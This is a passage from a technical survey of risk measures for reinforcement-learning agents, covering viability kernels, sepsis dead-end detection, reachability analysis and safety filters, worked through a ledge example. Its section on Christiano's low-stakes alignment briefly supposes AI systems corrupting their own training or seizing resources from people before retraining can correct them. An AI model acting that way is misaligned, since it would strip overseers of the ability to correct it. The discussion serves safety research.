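Heim and colleagues measure a state's safety by the number of actions that keep the system in the kernel, or by the volume of those actions if actions vary continuously. This measure is 1 in state 3 and 0 outside the kernel. A state-action pair has the same measure as the state it leads to, so an agent can use the measure to choose actions that leave it more ways to stay in the kernel.

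The ledge isn't in the strict kernel, so its measure is 0. With a risk limit of 0.1, one could instead count the actions that stay within the limit if the best recovery follows. Two of the four actions, retreating and freezing, qualify. Proceeding has a risk of 0.104, just over the limit. An agent that always picks at random among the four has a risk of 0.28.

According to Heim and colleagues, once the measure is above a chosen level, an agent can keep it there indefinitely. That doesn't follow from the definition, except at level zero. The measure counts safe actions for the next move only, so a state could have three safe actions that all lead to a state with just one.

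A learner can estimate the measure by trying actions. An action that causes a failure gets a measure of 0, and any other action gets the current estimate for the state it leads to. A Gaussian process, a statistical model with uncertainty estimates, fills in the values between samples. The learner uses a cautious estimate of the safe set to choose which actions to try, and a more optimistic one to update the measure. Without the optimistic estimate, it might permanently classify safe actions as unsafe.

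In simulations, a spaceship crashed in about 20 of 250 samples and a running robot's springy leg fell in about 40 of 500, a failure rate of about 8% in both cases. Each problem had one state variable and one action variable. Heim and colleagues recommend the approach for systems that are hard to model and where failures are costly but not critical.

### When a penalty for failure is enough

Engineers often subtract a large penalty from the reward when the agent fails, instead of using the kernel. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work out when such a penalty is enough. They call a value function safe if every policy optimal for it stays in the kernel whenever it starts there and earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

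They prove that any penalty above some finite size achieves this if outcomes are predictable and there is a limit on how long an agent outside the kernel can delay failure. The penalty must outweigh any reward the agent can collect before it fails, and discounting shrinks the penalty the longer failure is delayed, so the penalty their proof requires grows exponentially with the time to failure.

Suppose a safe route earns a reward of 0.5 per step forever, while a doomed route earns 1 per step until a crash. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 5. If the crash comes after ten steps, a penalty of 4.4 is enough to make the safe route better. If it comes after fifty, the penalty has to be about 960. A penalty tuned on early crashes could therefore be too small to keep an agent off routes that crash later.

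The result doesn't extend to agents that are allowed some risk. Suppose an agent on the ledge chooses between retreating and lunging, and lunging earns an extra reward g. Lunging adds 0.88 to the probability of harm. The agent always retreats if the penalty is above g/0.88 and always lunges if it is below. At exactly g/0.88, every mixture of the two is equally good, including lunging one time in eleven, which just meets a risk limit of 0.1, and lunging every time. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with their own two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are a poor tool when the permitted risk is above zero.

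A later paper, *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), combines the penalty with the count of safe actions. The agents it studies earn a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. In a state with n safe actions, a safe policy's entropy is at most ln n, which is 0 for one action and about 1.1 for three. An agent rewarded for entropy over many steps therefore has an incentive to avoid states with few safe actions, including those several steps ahead.

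The bonus also weakens the penalty. An agent that maximises entropy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes its random choices perfectly safe. But with a large enough penalty, the most likely action in each state is safe, and an engineer can deploy the agent so that it takes only those actions. A larger bonus requires a larger penalty, because a large enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

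In one experiment, a pendulum earned reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, which was further than its motor could hold it, and failed if it leaned beyond 90. With a larger entropy bonus, it stayed closer to upright and withstood more random disturbance of its actions. A simulated one-legged hopper also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and some of the trained agents stood still. The evidence that the bonus protects against disturbed actions comes only from experiments like these. Massiani and colleagues prove that, among safe policies, a larger bonus leads to a best policy that collects at least as much entropy, but not that such a policy withstands more disturbance.

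### Medical dead-ends

Doctors can't give patients treatments at random to learn which ones are fatal. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses hospital records to learn which treatments to avoid, rather than which one is best. It defines a medical dead-end as a condition in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

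The method uses two sets of rewards for the same records. The first gives −1 for a patient's death, and the second gives +1 for recovery. Each gives 0 for everything else, and neither uses a discount.

With the first set, the total for a patient is −1 if they die and 0 if they recover, so the expected total is minus the probability of death. A policy that maximises this total has the lowest possible probability of death. If Q_D*(s,a) is the best expected total after giving treatment a in state s, then −Q_D*(s,a) is the minimum probability of death after that treatment. Fatemi and colleagues split it into three parts:

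−Q_D* = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads straight to a dead-end, and F_D is the probability of immediate death. M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both at this step but dies later despite the best possible care. For proceeding on the ledge, P_D is 0, F_D is 0.1 and M_D is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, which add up to the same 0.104 as before. A state is a dead-end exactly when Q_D* is −1 for every treatment.

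The second set of rewards gives Q_R*, the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in either recovery or death, Q_R* equals 1 + Q_D*, so knowing both exactly would add no information. But both are estimated from limited data, so a second network that learns from recoveries provides a check on the one that learns from deaths.

Fatemi and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing treatments, which they call the security condition. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability at least λ, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. A treatment that does so 80% of the time should be given no more than 20% of the time. Nobody knows P_D and F_D directly, but they never add up to more than −Q_D*, so a policy meets the condition if it satisfies

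π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D*(s,a)

The condition is weak as a safety standard. On the ledge, it allows an agent to lunge up to 10% of the time and proceed up to 89.6% of the time. An agent that acts at both of these limits and freezes otherwise has a risk of 0.22, eleven times the minimum. Policy A has a lower risk, 0.112, but violates the condition because it proceeds 90% of the time. In state D, the condition gives every action a maximum probability of 0, which no policy can satisfy.

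### What the sepsis records showed

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used intensive-care records of 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. The records contain 44 measurements, which the researchers grouped into four-hour steps. The 25 possible treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

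A single set of measurements doesn't fully describe a patient, so one neural network condenses the patient's history into a state. Two others, the D-network and the R-network, then estimate Q_D* and Q_R* for all 25 treatments. Deaths were rare in the data, so each training batch of 64 steps included two final steps from patients who died. The test set was a fifth of the patients, 2,660 who survived and 282 who died.

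A treatment gets a red flag if its Q_D is below −0.25 and its Q_R is below 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. A patient's condition gets a flag if the median Q_D and median Q_R across the 25 treatments fall below the same thresholds.

The median protects against a bias in the minimum. If all 25 treatments had a true risk of 0.3, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate would average only about 0.2. But a red flag based on the median means only that the typical treatment is risky, not that every treatment will fail. If 13 treatments had a risk of 0.3 and the other 12 had none, the patient would get a red flag even though almost half the options were safe.

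Among patients who died, the red threshold flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death as harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. The threshold applies to the level of risk after a treatment, although Fatemi and colleagues describe the flagged treatments as ones that reduced the patients' chances of survival. If all 25 options had a risk of 0.3, all of them would be flagged, even though none would be worse than the others.

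A comparison of treatments gives better evidence on that point. Around the time of a patient's first flag, the treatments doctors gave had clearly worse estimates than the best five of the 25, even for patients who recovered. Still, the estimates come from the same networks, and nobody tested whether patients would have done better on the alternatives.

Flags on patients' conditions became more common as death approached. About 33% of the patients who died kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Forty-eight hours before their records ended, the method placed 2.7% of the patients who died and 0.2% of survivors in a dead-end. If those rates apply to the whole test group, they amount to about eight patients who died and five who survived. Since nobody survives a true dead-end, a flag that early is better read as a sign of high risk than as proof of a dead-end.

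To see what happens around a first flag, the researchers compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, all with at least 24 hours of records before the flag and 16 hours after it. The two groups had similar estimates before the flag, but afterwards the survivors' estimates improved while those of the patients who died fell sharply.

Fatemi and colleagues report that the estimates captured deterioration 4 to 8 hours before observed clinical interventions. But in their more detailed account, the estimates turned 4 to 8 hours before the flag, as fluids and vasopressors rose sharply, which would mean doctors were already responding. The lead is also only one or two of the four-hour steps in the data.

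"Death" in this study means the last recorded point for a patient who died, including cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. If doctors withdraw care from patients they consider beyond help, the records will show those patients dying, whether or not more treatment would have saved them. Fatemi and colleagues cite clinical notes about moving a patient to comfort care as confirmation that dead-ends exist, but such notes record the doctors' judgement as well as the patient's condition.

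The paper acknowledges that the method wasn't tested at another hospital and that clinicians weren't asked to review its advice. It also warns against using a flag to deny anyone treatment.

### Looking at the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an average can hide rare but disastrous outcomes. They use networks to estimate the distribution of outcomes for each treatment, then score the treatment by its conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst fraction α of those outcomes. They also lower the estimated value of treatments that are missing from the data, for much the same reason that a conservative critic raises its estimates of risk.

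They report warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the original method, and a 20% increase in detection.

Part of this could come from a stricter threshold. The total for each patient is either −1 or 0, so with exact estimates the size of the new score is the risk divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 0.1, retreating from the ledge scores 0.2 and freezing scores 0.5. Proceeding and lunging both score 1, although their risks are 0.104 and 0.9. With exact estimates, lowering the original threshold to a tenth of its value would give the same early warnings. Any further advantage must come from how the networks handle errors and missing data.

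### Recoveries that nobody can carry out

Minimum risk assumes that every later action is the best one available. Fatemi and colleagues' proof requires clinicians to know and give the best treatments at every later step, which no hospital can guarantee. The car at 30 metres has a minimum risk of 0, but it will crash if the driver hesitates for more than a quarter of a second.

A lack of information can raise an agent's risk more than a lack of skill. Suppose two ledges look identical, but on one, stepping left is safe and stepping right is fatal, and on the other, the reverse is true. An agent that knows which ledge it is on has a minimum risk of 0. If it can't tell and both are equally likely, its risk is 0.5 whatever it chooses.

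One reply is to take the minimum over a narrower set of policies. If every driver needs a quarter of a second to react, the car's kernel at 20 m/s begins at 30 metres instead of 25. If the agent can't tell the ledges apart, only policies that treat them alike should count, and the minimum becomes 0.5. Fatemi and colleagues partly do this by building the patient's state from measurements that doctors had. But the choice of which skills and information to assume can change the label, and somebody has to make it.

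The unrestricted minimum is still useful when it is high, because the state is then dangerous for any agent, however skilled. A low minimum shows only that some policy can keep the risk low.

### Treatments missing from the records

A learner can't discover a recovery that nobody tried. If the records from the ledge contain only proceeding and lunging, the lowest risk it can estimate from them is 0.125. The ledge then looks dangerous at a limit of 0.1, although retreating has a risk of 0.02. A neural network will also produce estimates for retreating and freezing, but these are guesses, and taking the minimum tends to select one that is too low. The estimated risk of the ledge can therefore be too high or too low.

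The sepsis study's 25 treatment options cover only fluids and vasopressors by design, so even a perfect estimate would not show whether surgery or a different antibiotic could save the patient.

Fatemi and colleagues reply that recognising bad treatments takes less data than finding the best one. They prove that the security condition can hold even if only the estimates for dead-ends have converged, because every path from a dead-end leads to death and the learner needn't compare distant alternatives. The proof requires that the other estimates not be too optimistic, and they note that neural networks can break this requirement. Wang and Zhang similarly guarantee recovery of only the part of the kernel that the recorded behaviour supports.

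### Warnings that come too late

A warning can't help once a state's minimum risk reaches 1. In predictable systems, that risk may rise from 0 to 1 almost at once. At 20 m/s, the car's minimum risk is 0 at 26 metres from the obstacle and 1 at 24 metres, and the car covers those two metres in a tenth of a second.

Warnings about actions can come earlier than warnings about states. Q_D* assigns a value to each treatment, so it can flag one that leads to a dead-end while the patient still has other options. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent can wander among dead-end squares for some time before it dies. The squares next to the dead-ends matter most, because they may offer the last chance to avoid them.

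A lower threshold also gives earlier warnings, which is the purpose of the yellow flags and of choosing p below 1, but it causes more false alarms. It doesn't help distinguish careless agents from careful ones in a recoverable state. The ledge's minimum risk is 0.02 for every agent, so a threshold low enough to raise an alarm for an agent that always lunges would also raise one for an agent that always retreats.

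## Risk under worst-case assumptions

Minimum risk is the risk when the agent does its best to avoid harm and its surroundings behave randomly, with known probabilities. Wind and other drivers may not follow known probabilities, so a cautious engineer may assume the worst about them. "Worst case" can also mean that the agent itself takes the most harmful actions available. For example, a car parked near a cliff may be safe even in the worst wind, but not if its driver chooses to drive over the edge.

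### Hostile surroundings

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, treats safety as a game between two players. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One player flies the first aircraft and tries to keep that distance, while the other flies the second and tries to get closer. The method treats the second aircraft as a disturbance. It limits how strong the disturbance can be but assigns no probabilities to its actions, and it assumes the most harmful action within those limits.

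Let l(s) be the safety margin in state s, for example the distance to an obstacle. It is positive outside the harm set and zero or negative inside. In discrete steps, the value of the game is

V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′)}

Here, a is the agent's action, d is the disturbance and s′ is the next state. V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from state s onward if the agent acts to maximize that margin and the disturbance acts to minimize it. If V(s) is positive, the agent can avoid harm whatever the disturbance does.

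A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the obstacle, stops with 5 metres to spare if it brakes at 8 m/s², so V is 5. Suppose a slippery road can reduce the braking by up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the reduction is always the full 2 m/s², so the car brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 33.3 metres to stop. V is then −3.3, because the car would stop 3.3 metres past the front of the obstacle if it could pass through it.

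The order of "max" and "min" matters because it lets the disturbance depend on the agent's action. Suppose an agent must step left or right, and a gust pushes it off a ledge if it blows the same way. A gust that responds to the step always causes harm. If the agent could feel the gust before stepping, it would never come to harm, and if both directions were chosen at random at the same moment, the risk would be 0.5. Bansal and colleagues explain that the worst-case order makes sense even if the wind doesn't react to the agent, because one of the possible winds is the worst for the chosen action, and a guarantee has to cover it.

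The robust viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever despite the disturbance. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes it as everything outside the set from which the disturbance can force harm. For the car at 20 m/s, the kernel begins at 33.3 metres, compared with the 25 metres the car needs on a dry road. Bansal and colleagues call the remaining states the effective unsafe set, which includes the harm set and all the states where the agent's best efforts may fail.

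### Robust risk compared with current-policy risk

In a version of the ledge example with probabilities, suppose a disturbance can add up to 0.10 to any action's chance of immediate harm on L, lowering the chance of ending safe by the same amount. The agent's robust risk is the lowest probability of harm that it can guarantee. In the worst case, retreating now has a risk of 0.12 and freezing has a risk of 0.15. Proceeding has a risk of 0.224 even if the agent retreats next time. The robust risk is therefore 0.12.

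The robust risk of 0.12 is higher than policy A's current-policy risk of 0.112, although policy A is the more reckless agent. The two figures rest on different assumptions about the world, so either can be larger. For an agent that always lunges, the current-policy risk is much larger, at 0.9 without any disturbance. With a limit of 0.1, the ledge counts as dangerous under the robust figure even for an agent that always retreats.

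Under the same disturbance, policy A's risk on the ledge is again higher than the best robust risk. It satisfies r = 0.192 + 0.18r, which gives r ≈ 0.234, about twice the best robust risk. Anyone who compares a robust estimate with a measured failure rate therefore needs to know whether the disturbance was present when the failures were counted.

The analyst also chooses how large the disturbance can be. If it could produce any outcome that has a positive probability, even retreating would lead to harm, and the ledge would be in the same class as state D.

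### Discounting the game

Like the equation for minimum risk, the equation for V can have several solutions without a discount. Learning methods can avoid this by shrinking later margins. A discrete version of the discounted game that Choi and colleagues discuss is

V(s) = min{l(s), γ max over a of min over d of V(s′)}

A margin at step t is now multiplied by γ^t. If γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting estimate.

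Discounting also removes information about how close a safe car is to crashing. Whether a car stops 5 metres or 200 metres from the obstacle, if it stays there its discounted margin shrinks towards zero as time passes, so it gets a value of 0. Every other state in the robust kernel gets the same value. The value still distinguishes these states from those where the disturbance can force a crash, which have negative values.

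Choi and colleagues point out that a flat value has no gradient, so a controller inside the safe set can't use it to decide which way to steer. A flat value also makes classification fragile, because a network that should output exactly zero will often be slightly off, and if the error is negative, a safe state is classified as unsafe.

### Computing reachable sets for larger systems

The classical way to solve the game is to divide the state space into a grid and compute V at every point. A grid with 200 points per variable has 8 million points for three variables and about 10²³ for ten.

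*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2025) presents a faster method for linear systems, whose rate of change is a weighted sum of the state, the agent's input and the disturbance. The method computes with whole geometric shapes instead of grid points. Because its running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables, Wetzlinger and Althoff can analyse systems with well over a hundred. When they can't find the exact unsafe set, they compute a larger set that is sure to contain it. This keeps the guarantee but labels some safe states unsafe.

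Neural networks can handle nonlinear systems with many variables, but without a guarantee. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train a network on the continuous-time form of the game over a limited horizon:

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0

H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, when the agent acts to raise V and the disturbance acts to lower it. The network learns by reducing its error in this equation at sampled states, and the result depends heavily on which states are sampled. Park and Tu's method, Steer2Reach, samples them from simulated runs in which the agent and the disturbance both act according to the network's current estimate of V, with some random noise, so training concentrates on the states that matter when the two oppose each other.

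They compared it with MPC-DeepReach, an earlier method that also learns from simulated plans but has a more complicated training procedure. "Overlap" in the table is the agreement between the states that a network classifies as safe and those from which its own controller stays safe. "Safe starts" is the percentage of starting states from which that controller avoids harm.

| Problem (number of variables) | MPC-DeepReach overlap | Steer2Reach overlap | MPC-DeepReach safe starts | Steer2Reach safe starts |
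|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone (2) | 0.969 | 0.975 | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Pursuit and evasion (3) | 0.991 | 0.985 | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| Racing car (7) | 0.960 | 0.736 | 82.1% | 71.9% |
| Quadrotor (13) | 0.988 | 0.954 | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| Publisher-subscriber (40) | 0.983 | 0.988 | 39.7% | 39.9% |

Steer2Reach took between 35% and 78% of the older method's training time. It did clearly worse on the racing car. Park and Tu attribute this to the car's equations at high speed, where small errors in a simulated run grow quickly and put the training samples in the wrong places. All results are averages over three random seeds.

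The tests that include a disturbance may also be too easy. The opposing player chooses its actions using the same learned value function as the agent, so it may not use an attack whose danger that function underestimates. A controller that survives these tests could still fail against a worst-case opponent.

### Learning the unsafe set from demonstrations

These methods need somebody to specify the harm set. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer it from safe demonstrations, by looking for rewarding behaviour that an expert could have chosen but avoided. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method instead recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

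They argue that an expert who never enters the harm set also never enters a state from which harm is unavoidable, since harm would follow. Conversely, anyone who avoids all such states avoids the harm set, because those states include it. The two rules permit exactly the same behaviour, so we can't tell from demonstrations which one the expert had in mind. For example, a driver who can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a driver who never crashes is never closer than that to the obstacle while heading towards it at that speed. We can't tell from the driver's record alone whether the rule was "don't hit the obstacle" or "don't get closer than your stopping distance".

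Qadri and colleagues then prove that an ideal learner converges on the larger set. A classifier compares the states the expert visits with those visited by a learner without constraints. Its optimal score for a state is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visiting frequency to the expert's, which is infinite if the expert never visits the state. The proof assumes that the expert varies its behaviour enough to visit every state from which harm is avoidable. Real demonstrations rarely include all of these states, and the classifier scores any safe state they miss as forbidden.

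The experiments used a simulated car with a position and a heading, and a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version of the car could adjust its speed and turning by up to 1.5, and the other version by up to 0.7. A disturbance of up to 0.6 could push either car in each direction. The researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations and inferred a constraint for each car. They also computed the true unavoidable-failure sets on a grid with 8 million points.

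The inferred constraints resembled the computed sets, and the less agile car's constraint extended further beyond the obstacle. The less agile car is the more informative test because the agile car can turn away so quickly that its unavoidable-failure set is almost the same as the obstacle. The agile car's result is therefore consistent with the method finding either one. According to Qadri and colleagues, this is why earlier work on agile systems made the method seem to find the harm set itself.

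An inferred constraint therefore depends on the expert's abilities. If the demonstrations come from a driver whose car can brake at only 4 m/s², the learned rule forbids being closer than 50 metres at 20 m/s. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² would avoid many states that are safe for it if it followed this rule.

Qadri and colleagues say that a constraint from a moderately agile system can also be too strict for a less agile one. That doesn't follow if, as they assume, the less agile system's unavoidable-failure set contains the more agile system's set. The less agile system already has to stay out of its own larger set, so the smaller one adds no restriction. For example, if a car with weak brakes starts braking 50 metres from an obstacle, in time to stop, it always has more room than a car with strong brakes would need.

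### A hostile agent

Maximum risk changes the assumption about the agent and leaves the world's probabilities alone. Its equation is the one for minimum risk with the worst next action in place of the best:

Q_max(s,a) = C(s) + (1 − C(s)) E[max over a′ of Q_max(s′,a′)]

The ledge's maximum risk is still 0.9, and open ground has the same maximum risk only because the agent can walk from there to the ledge.

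The main weakness of maximum risk is that it spreads back from a dangerous state to every state that can lead there, however many bad decisions that would take. In the ledge example, the agent's run ends if it survives a lunge. If it could instead walk back and lunge again, its maximum risk would satisfy r = 0.9 + 0.1r, which gives r = 1 in every state from which it could return to the ledge. A car heading towards an obstacle on a straight road also has a maximum risk of 1 at any distance, because its driver might never brake.

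A short horizon helps only a little. The maximum risk on open ground is 0 over one step but 0.9 over two. At a limit of 0.1, O, L and D all count as dangerous under maximum risk, so an overseer can't use it to decide which of them to worry about. A low maximum risk is still useful because it shows that a state is safe for any agent, including a malicious one.

### Minimal and maximal sets

Control engineers describe both extremes with sets of states instead of probabilities. A backward reachable set contains the states from which a system reaches a target at a given time. A backward reachable tube contains those from which it does so at any time within a horizon. The tube is usually the right choice for safety. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 24 metres from a barrier. It hits the barrier after 1.2 seconds if it doesn't brake and after 2 seconds if it brakes as hard as it can. If the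 barrier is thin and the car breaks through it, there may be no single moment at which every choice puts the car in the barrier, so the backward reachable set for any one time may leave this state out. The tube includes it because every choice leads to a collision at some time.

*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) defines minimal and maximal versions of both reachable sets and reachable tubes. The table applies the tubes to the car at 20 m/s, with the harm set as the target and a road that can reduce braking by up to 2 m/s². The rows with a disturbance follow the definitions of Wetzlinger and Althoff.

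| Tube | A state belongs to it if | Car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | For every sequence of actions, there exists a time at which harm occurs | Closer than 25 m |
| Minimal, with disturbance | For every sequence of actions, there exist a disturbance and a time at which harm occurs | Closer than 33.3 m |
| Maximal | There exist a sequence of actions and a time at which harm occurs | Any distance |
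| Maximal, with disturbance | There exists a sequence of actions such that, for every disturbance, there exists a time at which harm occurs | Any distance |

The names "minimal tube" and "maximal tube" describe the size of each set, not how dangerous its states are. Control makes the minimal tube as small as possible, leaving only the states where harm is unavoidable. In a predictable system, the minimal tube contains the states with a minimum risk of 1, and the maximal tube contains those with a maximum risk of 1.

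The calculation adds to the confusion because the minimal tube comes from a maximum. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, "for every action" becomes a maximum over actions in the equation, and "there exists an action" becomes a minimum. Even Chen and colleagues in one place describe the minimal tube as the states that "could lead to danger", which is closer to the meaning of the maximal tube.

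The maximal version with a disturbance isn't the worst case either. Researchers mostly use it when the target is a goal, so the disturbance works against the agent. When the target is harm, this version contains the states from which an agent could force harm even if the disturbance worked to prevent it. In the worst case, both would work toward harm, and a state would be included if some actions and some disturbance could together lead to harm.

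Two definitions can also mean nearly the same thing even though their wording is in the opposite order. Bansal and colleagues call a state unsafe if there exists a strategy for the disturbance such that, for every control, harm follows. Wetzlinger and Althoff say that for every input there exists a disturbance that leads to harm. The disturbance responds to the agent in both definitions, because a strategy is a rule that turns the agent's actions into disturbances. But a strategy can use only what the agent has done so far, while Wetzlinger and Althoff let the disturbance depend on the agent's whole plan.

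Wetzlinger and Althoff name their sets after the quantifiers because they found conflicting uses of "minimal", "maximal", "minmax" and "maxmin" in the literature.

### Limiting the adversary

A risk estimate can assume that the agent goes wrong to a limited extent, a middle case between keeping to its policy and being fully hostile. One way to set the limit is to let an adversary move a small share of the policy's probability in each state to other actions.

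Suppose the adversary can move 0.05 of policy A's probability on the ledge. The most harmful change moves it from retreating to lunging. The agent then retreats with probability 0.05, proceeds with probability 0.9 and lunges with probability 0.05. Its risk satisfies r = 0.001 + 0.09 + 0.045 + 0.18r, so r ≈ 0.166, compared with 0.112 for the unaltered policy.

For an agent that always retreats, this limit also distinguishes the ledge from flat ground with a 2% chance of a harmful stumble, which current-policy risk can't do. Moving 0.05 of the agent's probability from retreating to lunging raises its risk on the ledge from 0.02 to 0.064. On flat ground, the risk stays at 0.02 because no action there is worse than retreating.

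Even if the change in policy at each step is limited, its effects can add up over a long run. An agent that would always stay on open ground now approaches the ledge one time in twenty, so it eventually gets there, and its risk on O rises from 0 to 0.064.

Another way is to limit how long the adversary is in control. Let it choose the next k actions, after which the best possible recovery takes over. With k = 0 this is minimum risk, and each further step takes the worst action given the risks from the round before:

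| Hostile steps before recovery | Risk on O | Risk on L | Risk in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The number of steps now distinguishes all three states. The ledge is one bad action away from disaster, open ground is two away, and in D the agent's actions make no difference.

If the adversary controls a single action and the agent otherwise follows policy A, the risk depends on whether the adversary must act immediately. On open ground, an adversary that must act immediately can only make the agent stay or approach, and the risk remains 0.112. If the adversary can wait until policy A leads the agent onto the ledge, it can make the agent lunge there, and the risk is 0.9.

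### Low stakes

In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano applies a condition of this kind to training AI systems. He calls a situation low-stakes if very little depends on any small number of decisions. In such a situation, for example, AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. If they began to misbehave, people could collect new data and retrain them before anything irreversible happened.

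In his formal version, U_t(y) is the expected utility if the system gives output y at time t and is aligned from then on, meaning that it does what people want. No single output can change this utility by more than ρ. The latency k is the number of decisions between collecting data and deploying a system trained on it. The goal is for the total utility over T decisions to be within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve. The average loss per decision would then shrink towards zero as T grows. After 10,000 decisions, it would be at most about a hundredth of ρk, up to a constant factor.

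The proof that a good training objective would be enough breaks the total loss into losses from single decisions. U_t(y) assumes output y at time t and aligned behavior from time t + 1 onward. The total loss is therefore the sum of the losses from each output compared with the aligned one.

The ledge example illustrates this sum. If harm is a loss of 1, a bad action on open ground adds 0.02 to the expected loss, since the agent can still retreat. A bad action on the ledge adds 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88. Together they add 0.9, which is the risk on O after two hostile steps. So ρ must cover every state the agent can reach before retraining. Someone who checked only open ground would find a ρ of 0.02 and expect two mistakes to add at most 0.04.

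Christiano's bound has been proved only for convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor solution, and for a fixed target. He expects something similar to hold for neural networks. He also warns that low-stakes settings can still be unsafe. If people can't understand what the systems are doing, thousands of small changes can make matters worse without any single disaster. Retraining may not reverse these changes, because it corrects only what the training objective recognises as bad.

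### Random mistakes

A hostile adversary may be too pessimistic a model for an agent that simply makes errors. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the agent's next n actions with uniformly random ones and then let its policy resume. The criticality of a moment is the expected loss of discounted reward that results:

c(t, n; π) = E[R under π] − E[R under π with n random actions from time t]

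An earlier short paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), uses the same definition. It cautions against basing the altered behaviour on the agent's own policy, because the policy may not account for its own failings.

If the only reward is a penalty of 1 for harm, with no discount, criticality is the increase in risk. On the ledge, one random action followed by policy A has a risk of 0.273, so the criticality is 0.161. On open ground, one random action makes no difference, because staying and approaching have the same risk under policy A. Two random actions add 0.080 to the risk, and three add 0.125. These figures rise gradually, whereas with a hostile agent they jump to 0.9.

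Criticality measures how much the agent's choices matter, not how dangerous a state is. It is 0 in state D, although harm there is certain. For an agent that always lunges, it is −0.59 on the ledge, because acting at random would be better.

With four actions, there are over a million possible sequences of ten random steps, so Grushin and colleagues estimate the average from repeated simulations. They also stop counting reward after h steps. If changes in reward are equally likely at every step, the share they miss is γ^h, which is less than 1% after 459 steps with γ = 0.99. This assumption, which they acknowledge as a limitation, fits poorly when harm comes once and late.

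These simulations are too slow to run while an agent is acting. The method therefore uses a quick substitute, such as the gap between the agent's estimates for its best and worst actions, and measures beforehand how this substitute relates to true criticality. That relationship gives a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can tolerate before the loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. In the 2023 paper, "likely" means a chance of at least 5%. The substitute can miss dangers several steps away. Under policy A on open ground, the gap between the two actions is zero, even though three random actions would add more than 0.1 to the risk.

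Grushin and colleagues tested the method on the Atari games Pong and Beamrider. In Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest safety margins, over nine times the share expected by chance. They suggest that supervising only those moments could prevent about half of the losses. The supervisor would have to know a better action and take it in time, and the 47% figure doesn't measure whether a supervisor could do that.

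## Risk when a safety filter or fallback controller can step in

In many machines, a learned policy proposes actions, and a safety filter blocks or replaces those that look too risky, sometimes by giving control to a fallback policy. The risk depends on the learned policy, the fallback and the rule for switching between them. It is usually lower than the learned policy's risk without the filter, but it needn't equal the minimum risk, because the filter leaves most actions alone and the fallback may be a simple routine such as braking.

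The action risk of proceeding on the ledge shows how much the choice matters. It is 0.1 plus 0.2 times the risk of still being on the ledge:

| If the agent is still on L | Risk from there | Action risk of proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| It continues with policy A | 0.112 | 0.122 |
| The fallback policy freezes | 0.05 | 0.110 |
| It makes the best recovery (retreats) | 0.02 | 0.104 |
| It does the worst thing possible (lunges) | 0.9 | 0.28 |

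With a limit of 0.12, a filter that assumes policy A stops the agent from proceeding, while one that assumes freezing allows it. The first three figures are close together because the agent is still on the ledge only one time in five.

The risk also depends on how the filter intervenes. If it replaces every attempt to proceed with freezing, an agent with policy A retreats with probability 0.1 and freezes with probability 0.9, and its risk on L is 0.047. If the filter instead removes proceeding as an option and the agent follows policy A among the remaining actions, the agent always retreats, and its risk is 0.02.

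The figure of 0.110 also assumes that the fallback takes over at the next step. Suppose a filter allows any action whose risk is at most 0.11 if the agent freezes afterwards. Proceeding, at 0.110, just passes. If the agent is still on the ledge at the next step, the same check lets it proceed again, so the freeze never happens. Policy A keeps its risk of 0.112 and an agent that always proceeds has a risk of 0.125, both above the limit even though every action passed the check.

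### A critic for the policy it filters

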